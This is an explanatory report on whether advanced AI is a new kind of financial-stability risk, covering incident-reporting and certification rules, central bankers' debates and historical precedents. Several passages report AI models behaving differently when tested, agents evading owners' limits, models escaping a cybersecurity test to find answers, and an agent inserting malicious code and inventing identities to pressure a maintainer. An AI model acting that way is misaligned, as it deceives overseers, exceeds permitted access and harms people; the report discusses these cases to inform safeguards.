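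Requirements to report problems with the models themselves are much less extensive. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which can include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The reports go to the state's emergency services office, not to a financial regulator. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it defines these mainly by the harm they have caused. Paulson wants reporting at the "first sign" of danger, before any harm occurs, and only the California law comes close to requiring this.

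The American accord leaves reviews to the companies, so for now the administration has chosen self-policing over certification. The California law on incident reports also makes large developers publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but the state does not approve models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the developers' cooperation. The EU's AI Act goes furthest, requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but companies do not need permission to release one.

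The value of a certificate would also depend on the quality of the tests. Breeden cited evidence that some models behave differently in testing than in real use. A model that can detect that it is being tested may pass and then misbehave in a bank. Regulators would therefore need to keep monitoring certified models after release, which makes the incident reports more important.

**Shared defences.** Britain's banks and authorities plan together for disruption through an industry group, and the country's cybersecurity agency offers some free tools. The EU has created a reserve of private security companies that can help essential services after a major attack. The American cybersecurity agency offers critical infrastructure operators free scans of their systems for known flaws. None of these measures gives a small bank or a rural hospital the kind of access to frontier models that JPMorgan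 had in April. Paulson's idea of shared "capabilities" could close that gap if it included such access.

Officials had begun to examine AI companies' debts well before Paulson asked them to. The Federal Reserve's November report covered data-centre debt, and the ECB has studied off-balance-sheet commitments. In July, PYMNTS reported on the US Treasury's draft study. The Bank of England is running an exercise in which private credit funds, banks and investors explain how they would react to a downturn, then respond to each other's answers. Regulators should learn more from these efforts about who would lose money, but the efforts have not yet led to new disclosure rules for circular deals.

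The US has loosened limits on the lending itself, while the EU has tightened them. In December 2025, two of the three main US federal bank regulators withdrew guidance that had discouraged banks from lending to companies with very high debts. Paulson is asking them to tighten again. EU law required member states from April 2026 to cap the leverage of funds that mainly make loans. The cap is 1.75 if investors can withdraw on request and 3 if they cannot. The higher cap is about the same as the American limit for business development companies. The European caps are binding and cover private credit, but they don't apply when an AI company borrows directly from bond investors.

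**Competitiveness.** Trump wants the Super Intelligence Force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World". That matches Paulson's aim, but the announcement of the force included no plan for making chips cheaper.

### Are the authorities too slow?

British MPs on the Treasury Committee complained in January 2026 that the authorities' "wait-and-see" approach exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The Bank of England answered in April with a letter setting out its existing work on AI. At the central bankers' annual conference in Jackson Hole that summer, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier urged bank regulators to address AI's risks early, according to Crosman (2026), *5 dystopian AI futures bankers heard about at Jackson Hole*.

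Breeden's own figures support the complaint. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in the two years that a new financial rule might easily take. The risk of a crisis does not necessarily grow at the same rate, but a delay like Britain's five-year wait for the first cloud designations would still be too slow for AI agents.

The same arithmetic also supports the officials who want to wait, because a detailed rule about today's models could be obsolete before it took effect. It might then keep banks from using better defences, or favour large companies that can afford to comply. Bessent's argument about the drawbacks of not adopting AI applies here too. Barr wants stronger guardrails but agrees that regulators have to balance stability against innovation.

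The strength of this argument depends on the rule. A certification system that delays every new model is a real burden, and officials may not know enough yet to run one well. Incident reporting is less burdensome, and a government can drop it if the reports prove useless. A rule can also require a result without mentioning AI. Since March 2025, British financial firms have had to show that they can keep important services within set limits on disruption, even in severe scenarios. That rule will still make sense after today's models are replaced, so the fear of early mistakes is a weak reason to delay similar rules.

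Agents are the hardest case for this approach because some existing rules depend on who made a decision. Banks are already finding agents in their customers' accounts. If an agent misunderstands a customer and pays the wrong company, who bears the loss under payment law depends on whether she authorised the payment. Breeden listed this among the questions regulators still have to answer, and the British Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should apply to agents.

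## Is advanced AI a new kind of financial risk, or a familiar one made larger?

Most of the ways AI could cause a financial crisis are familiar, though AI could make them larger and faster. The main exception is an AI agent that works around the limits its owner set, because many banks could be running copies of it and the copies might all do this on the same day. But even a familiar danger can defeat existing safeguards if it moves quickly enough.

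### The argument for novelty

Paulson, Breeden, Bailey and others have each made part of the case that AI is a new kind of financial risk. Put together, it goes like this:

1. AI is a tool inside financial firms, a weapon against them and a major asset class, all at once.
2. Its abilities change faster than regulators can write rules.
3. Nobody can fully explain its decisions, including the people who built it.
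4. It may act outside its operators' control.
5. A single event could therefore hit firms' operations, asset prices and jobs together.
6. No earlier financial risk had these features, so AI is a new kind of risk.

The conclusion is ambiguous because a risk can be new in two ways. It can start or spread through a mechanism that no earlier crisis had, or it can differ from earlier risks only in size or speed.

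A more practical test is whether each premise points to a plausible failure that today's tools would neither prevent nor contain. Whether the mechanism is new doesn't settle this. A bank run by depositors' AI agents would be a familiar kind of event, but an emergency loan might arrive too late. A trading loss with a new cause might do no lasting harm if the bank had enough capital to absorb it.

### The case that AI is a familiar risk

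Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz argued in *On AI and Financial Stability* (Money and Banking, November 2024) that current forms of AI would probably amplify existing threats. They expected more herding, more dependence on a few suppliers and closer connections between markets, and they wanted authorities to adapt the tools they already had. They said regulators should check whether circuit breakers can cope with AI-driven herding in more markets, and that emergency lending should become widely available and "truly automatic". They also said banks should hold more capital and cash if AI makes markets more volatile.

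A strong argument for this position is that many of the tools work whatever the trigger. A bank that funds 8% of its assets with its own money survives a loss equal to 5% of its assets, whether the cause is bad mortgages, a dishonest trader or a faulty model.

Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank and former chief economist of the IMF, developed the point at the Jackson Hole conference in August 2026. In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, he notes that finance already deals with people whose decisions nobody can explain by demanding capital and collateral from them, and with people whose interests differ from their employers' by supervising them and making them share the losses. If one participant is much cleverer than the rest, regulators can limit its size and leverage and encourage competition. He asks whether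 humans are any easier to explain or keep in line than AI.

Rajan also doubts that AI systems will all behave alike. He asked three models to rewrite "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly and got three quite different verses. This is weak evidence about markets, since there are many good ways to rewrite a nursery rhyme but perhaps only one obvious response to a bank run. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) offers better support, reporting that two types of AI behaved very differently in the same simulations, but it also concludes that the choice of AI architecture is itself a source of instability.

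The position is incomplete because capital can absorb losses but cannot repair corrupted records. Repairing them requires backups and recovery plans, which are much less well tested than capital rules.

Cecchetti has since become a little more cautious. In December 2025 he and three co-authors asked whether existing tools for managing systemic risk would be enough, and answered with "a qualified 'yes'". They thought that concentration among AI providers, the use of similar models and cyberattacks might require changes beyond the current framework for banks. The qualification is broad, since these are three of the four main vulnerabilities that the FSB had named a year earlier. In their January 2026 note, Cecchetti and colleagues added that further advances in AI might require an entirely new approach to regulation.

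He and Schoenholtz wrote about AI again in August 2026, in Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, but they discussed interest rates rather than financial stability. They neither repeated nor withdrew their earlier view.

Their 2024 essay offered reassurance only about the AI of the time. They called autonomous agents "the hard part" and warned that people might one day be unable to step in quickly enough, in which case only public AI systems acting at a similar speed could protect the financial system. Barr has since reported that large banks are finding agents in their customers' accounts, which makes this warning more relevant. People who cite the essay today as proof that AI is nothing new are leaving the warning out.

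### Brunnermeier's futures

Brunnermeier made the fullest case that the risk is new at the same conference. Economists have long studied asymmetric information, in which one side knows something the other doesn't. A used-car seller, for example, may know that the engine is failing, but the buyer would understand the problem if told. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, describes a deeper problem that he calls "asymmetric understanding". AI has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and can predict how people will respond, but people may lack the concepts to understand an AI system's reasons.

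His example is a game of Go from March 2016, in which the program AlphaGo played a move so strange that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game. The asymmetry disappeared once experts had worked out the move's logic, but the human champion had already lost by then.

Brunnermeier imagines several futures in which something similar happens to finance. In one, human traders cannot understand why prices move. This makes them reluctant to buy when a price falls, so it falls further, and less sophisticated investors eventually leave the market. In another, AI traders can predict a central bank's reactions better than it can predict theirs. They arrange their investments so that the central bank has to rescue them, and officials realise this only afterwards. In a third, people come to depend on AI and forget how to manage without it, as drivers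 with satellite navigation forget how to read maps.

His remedies reverse much of what central banks have done for decades. He wants simple, strict rules instead of finely tuned ones. He also wants central banks to be less predictable, using genuine randomness within announced limits. Markets would have separate venues for AI and human trading, so people could keep trading if the AI venue broke down. He discusses separate press conferences for people and machines, though he thinks this would only partly help.

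These are scenarios for planning, and Brunnermeier thinks AI's benefits probably outweigh the dangers he describes. Saphir, who covered the conference for Reuters, reports that Susan Collins, president of the Boston Fed, thought papers like his could help a "robust conversation" by setting out stark alternatives. But Collins and other central bankers there were more focused on more immediate problems.

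Some evidence suggests that prices could become less informative, but for more ordinary reasons that don't require an AI system humans cannot understand. Foucault told the Atlanta Fed session that American analysts had become better at forecasting companies' earnings in the short run but worse at forecasting them several years ahead. He and two colleagues link this to new kinds of data, which mostly help with short-term forecasts. He also warned that firms which use AI to extract information from market prices reduce the rewards for those who do the original research.

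Human investors can also create the central bank's trap without AI. If hedge funds borrow so heavily against government bonds that a half-point rise in interest rates would force them all to sell, the central bank may put off the rise even if inflation is high enough to justify it. AI traders might find this situation sooner and hide it better than humans would. Brunnermeier points out that the threat works only if the financial system is fragile. If he is right, existing tools that limit leverage would contain much of the danger, even though it is partly new.

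### Testing the premises

The internet was already a tool, a weapon and an asset class in 2000. Banks were using it, the ILOVEYOU worm spread through it that May, and dotcom shares were collapsing. The combination is therefore not new, although banks could have managed without the internet far more easily then than now.

Even if each risk is familiar, their combination could matter if it makes separate disasters happen together. Suppose a widely used model fails badly once in 50 years on average, and AI shares crash equally often. If the two are unrelated, both happen in the same year about once in 2,500 years. If half of the model failures also cause a crash, that rises to about once in 100 years. A regulator who tests banks against one disaster at a time will greatly underestimate the chance of facing both.

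Brunnermeier proposes a useful stress test in which a widely used model fails or its developer suddenly withdraws it. Supervisors would check whether banks could switch to a rival model or an older one. Brunnermeier cites the withdrawal of Mythos in June 2026 as an example of AI dependence. That episode makes the scenario realistic, but it doesn't show how banks would cope if they relied on the model to approve payments.

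The speed of AI progress is a serious problem for any plan to license models. Brunnermeier compares AI models with aspirin, which went on sale in 1899, more than 70 years before scientists explained how it worked. Doctors could prescribe it safely before then because its effects stayed the same and didn't depend on whether it was being tested. An AI model may change with every update, and it may detect a test and behave differently, so a single approval soon loses its value.

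Unlike aspirin, banks also change after they are approved, and they may behave better during inspections. Supervisors respond by monitoring them continuously and withdrawing their licences if necessary. The same approach could work for AI models, so their rapid change makes supervision harder and more expensive but doesn't clearly require a new kind of supervision.

Brunnermeier wants supervisors to have a more capable model than any that companies release to the public. In practice, a developer would have to hold back each model until it had given regulators a better one. That might slow the industry by a model generation and, like Paulson's certification, would not bind foreign developers.

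The difficulty of explaining AI's decisions seems less dangerous by itself, because markets can recover before people understand what went wrong. Brunnermeier's first scenario suggests that they cannot, which would make the problem grave. But in the Flash Crash of May 2010, buyers returned within minutes, and regulators did not publish their full explanation until almost five months later. Buyers needed to know roughly what the companies were worth, and they could judge that without knowing why prices had fallen. That judgment would be harder in a longer fall mixed with real bad news.

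Loss of control is the most troubling premise. The attack on Hugging Face began when OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to get out of a cybersecurity test and went looking for the answers. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

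The testers had switched off some safeguards in both cases, so the results do not show how often such things happen in normal use. Brunnermeier treats human rogue traders as the precedent. In 1995, Nick Leeson bankrupted Barings, a British bank, with trading losses he had hidden from it. The Bank of England let Barings fail, the Dutch bank ING bought it for £1, and the financial system kept working.

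ING could rescue Barings because it had not been hit by a rogue trader at the same time. Unlike human rogue traders, who act separately, copies of an AI agent can share a hidden fault. If the agents at 50 banks all evaded their limits on the same day, there might be no healthy bank left to buy the others. Exchanges and brokers can block suspicious orders, which would help as long as the agents could not get around those controls too. Although nobody has seen anything like this in a bank, it is the best candidate for a failure that existing tools would neither prevent nor contain. It combines an old vulnerability, shared exposures, with a new mechanism.

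The last premise, that one event could hit operations, prices and jobs together, is too strong. A computer system can fail in an hour and share prices can fall in a day, but employers take years to reorganise work around a new technology. Money and Banking cites a survey in which economists expected unemployment to differ little between slow and rapid AI progress. Judge (2026) calls AI a "coin-flip of nightmares", with financial instability on one side and a huge employment shock on the other. If he is right, one event is unlikely to cause both, though financial instability could still lead to the ordinary job losses of a recession.

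Other combinations are more plausible. Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Monetary Policy*, warns that AI might push up share prices while making companies less efficient as they learn to use it. Inflation and financial fragility could then arrive together. Raising interest rates to reduce inflation might set off a crash, and cutting them to support markets would make inflation worse. Lenzu still thinks central banks can keep the same goals but need to adjust their existing methods.

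Markets have already absorbed some AI shocks. In early 2026, fears that AI agents would replace business software cut the software industry's market value by about a fifth within weeks, according to Brunnermeier. No banking crisis followed, but shareholders rather than lenders bore most of the losses.

### What happened to earlier claims of novelty?

People have often said that an innovation would change the nature of financial risk. Four cases are especially useful for comparison.

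| Innovation or threat | What seemed new | What happened | What authorities added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio insurance | Programs that sold automatically as prices fell | Contributed to the crash of October 1987 | Market-wide circuit breakers |
| Credit derivatives | Banks could pay others to take on the risk of default | Concealed large risks before 2008 | Rules on collateral, reporting and central clearing |
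| High-frequency trading | Trading too fast for people to follow | Flash Crash of 2010, mostly reversed within minutes | Pauses in individual shares, checks on orders |
| Climate change | Damage with no precedent in financial data | No financial crisis so far | Scenario exercises covering decades |

Most people who called credit derivatives new were optimistic about them, expecting them to spread risk among the investors best able to bear it. Instead, the insurer AIG promised to cover other firms' losses on a vast scale without setting aside enough money to pay, and the US government had to rescue it. Although the contracts were new, an insurer with too few reserves was a very old problem. Rajan does not dismiss such warnings lightly, having warned at Jackson Hole in 2005 that financial innovation might be making the world riskier.

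High-frequency trading did less harm than many people feared. Cecchetti and colleagues note that supervisors never matched the traders' technology, with no apparent systemic consequences. They do not expect the same outcome with AI, because firms are adopting it much more widely. They think AI is more like complex derivatives before 2008, when banks often knew far more about the risks than supervisors did.

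Climate change differs from the other cases because its main damage may still lie ahead. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, warned about it in 2015. In the Bank's 2022 exercise, climate risks reduced banks' and insurers' annual profits by roughly 10% to 15% on average, which is costly but bearable. American regulators withdrew their climate guidance for large banks in October 2025. Banks mostly have years to adjust their lending to climate change, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if an AI model failed overnight. But it does show that officials can lose interest in a new risk before anyone knows whether the warnings were right.

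The historical cases partly support both views. In the first three, the underlying weakness was old, as the sceptics would expect, but regulators lacked a tool they needed and added it only after the damage. Sceptics now routinely cite circuit breakers in reply to people who say AI is different, but circuit breakers exist because of a crash in which automatic trading played a part. The cases are also a biased sample, since we remember the innovations that went wrong. Cecchetti and colleagues list others that changed finance profoundly, including the telegraph and the cash machine, which few people now think of as causes of crises.

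### Which policies depend on the answer?

Better data on leverage, working backups and tests of what banks would do without a particular model are worthwhile whether AI is a new kind of risk or a familiar one made larger. So is emergency lending that starts automatically once a bank has pledged collateral, because speed alone justifies it. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that authorities might even use AI to manage such lending. That would be fast, but it would also let an AI agent lend public money, with the same control problems as any other AI agent.

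The choice between finely tuned and blunt rules does depend on the answer. Suppose a bank must fund 8% of its risk-weighted assets with its own money, and it holds loans worth 100 that its model classifies as very safe, with a weight of 20%. It needs only 8% × 20, or 1.6. A blunt rule that ignores risk might require 5. If the loans lose 4, the bank survives with 5 but not with 1.6. If the loans are safe, the blunt rule ties up an extra 3.4 unnecessarily and discourages sensible lending. Blunt rules therefore become more attractive if AI can find investments that look safe to a regulator but aren't. Many banks already face both kinds of rule, so regulators could shift the balance gradually.

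Separate markets for human traders are a harder choice. Splitting buyers and sellers between two venues makes it more difficult for them to find each other, which would cost money every day. The human venue would also need enough regular business to be useful in an emergency. Making central banks deliberately unpredictable is riskier still. If Brunnermeier is wrong about AI traders, investors would demand higher returns for the uncertainty, which would raise borrowers' costs. Rajan says policy changes of this kind need more experience and debate, and he seems right about these two proposals.

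His caution is less persuasive about agents that evade controls, because the first bad experience might involve many banks at once. Regulators could require another firm, such as a broker or an exchange, to enforce the most important limits on a bank's agent, using systems the agent cannot change. They could also stop the largest banks from letting copies of the same agent control large payments until each bank had shown that it could shut down its own copy and keep working. Both rules would be simple to relax later if agents turned out to be easier to control than the tests of 2026 suggest.
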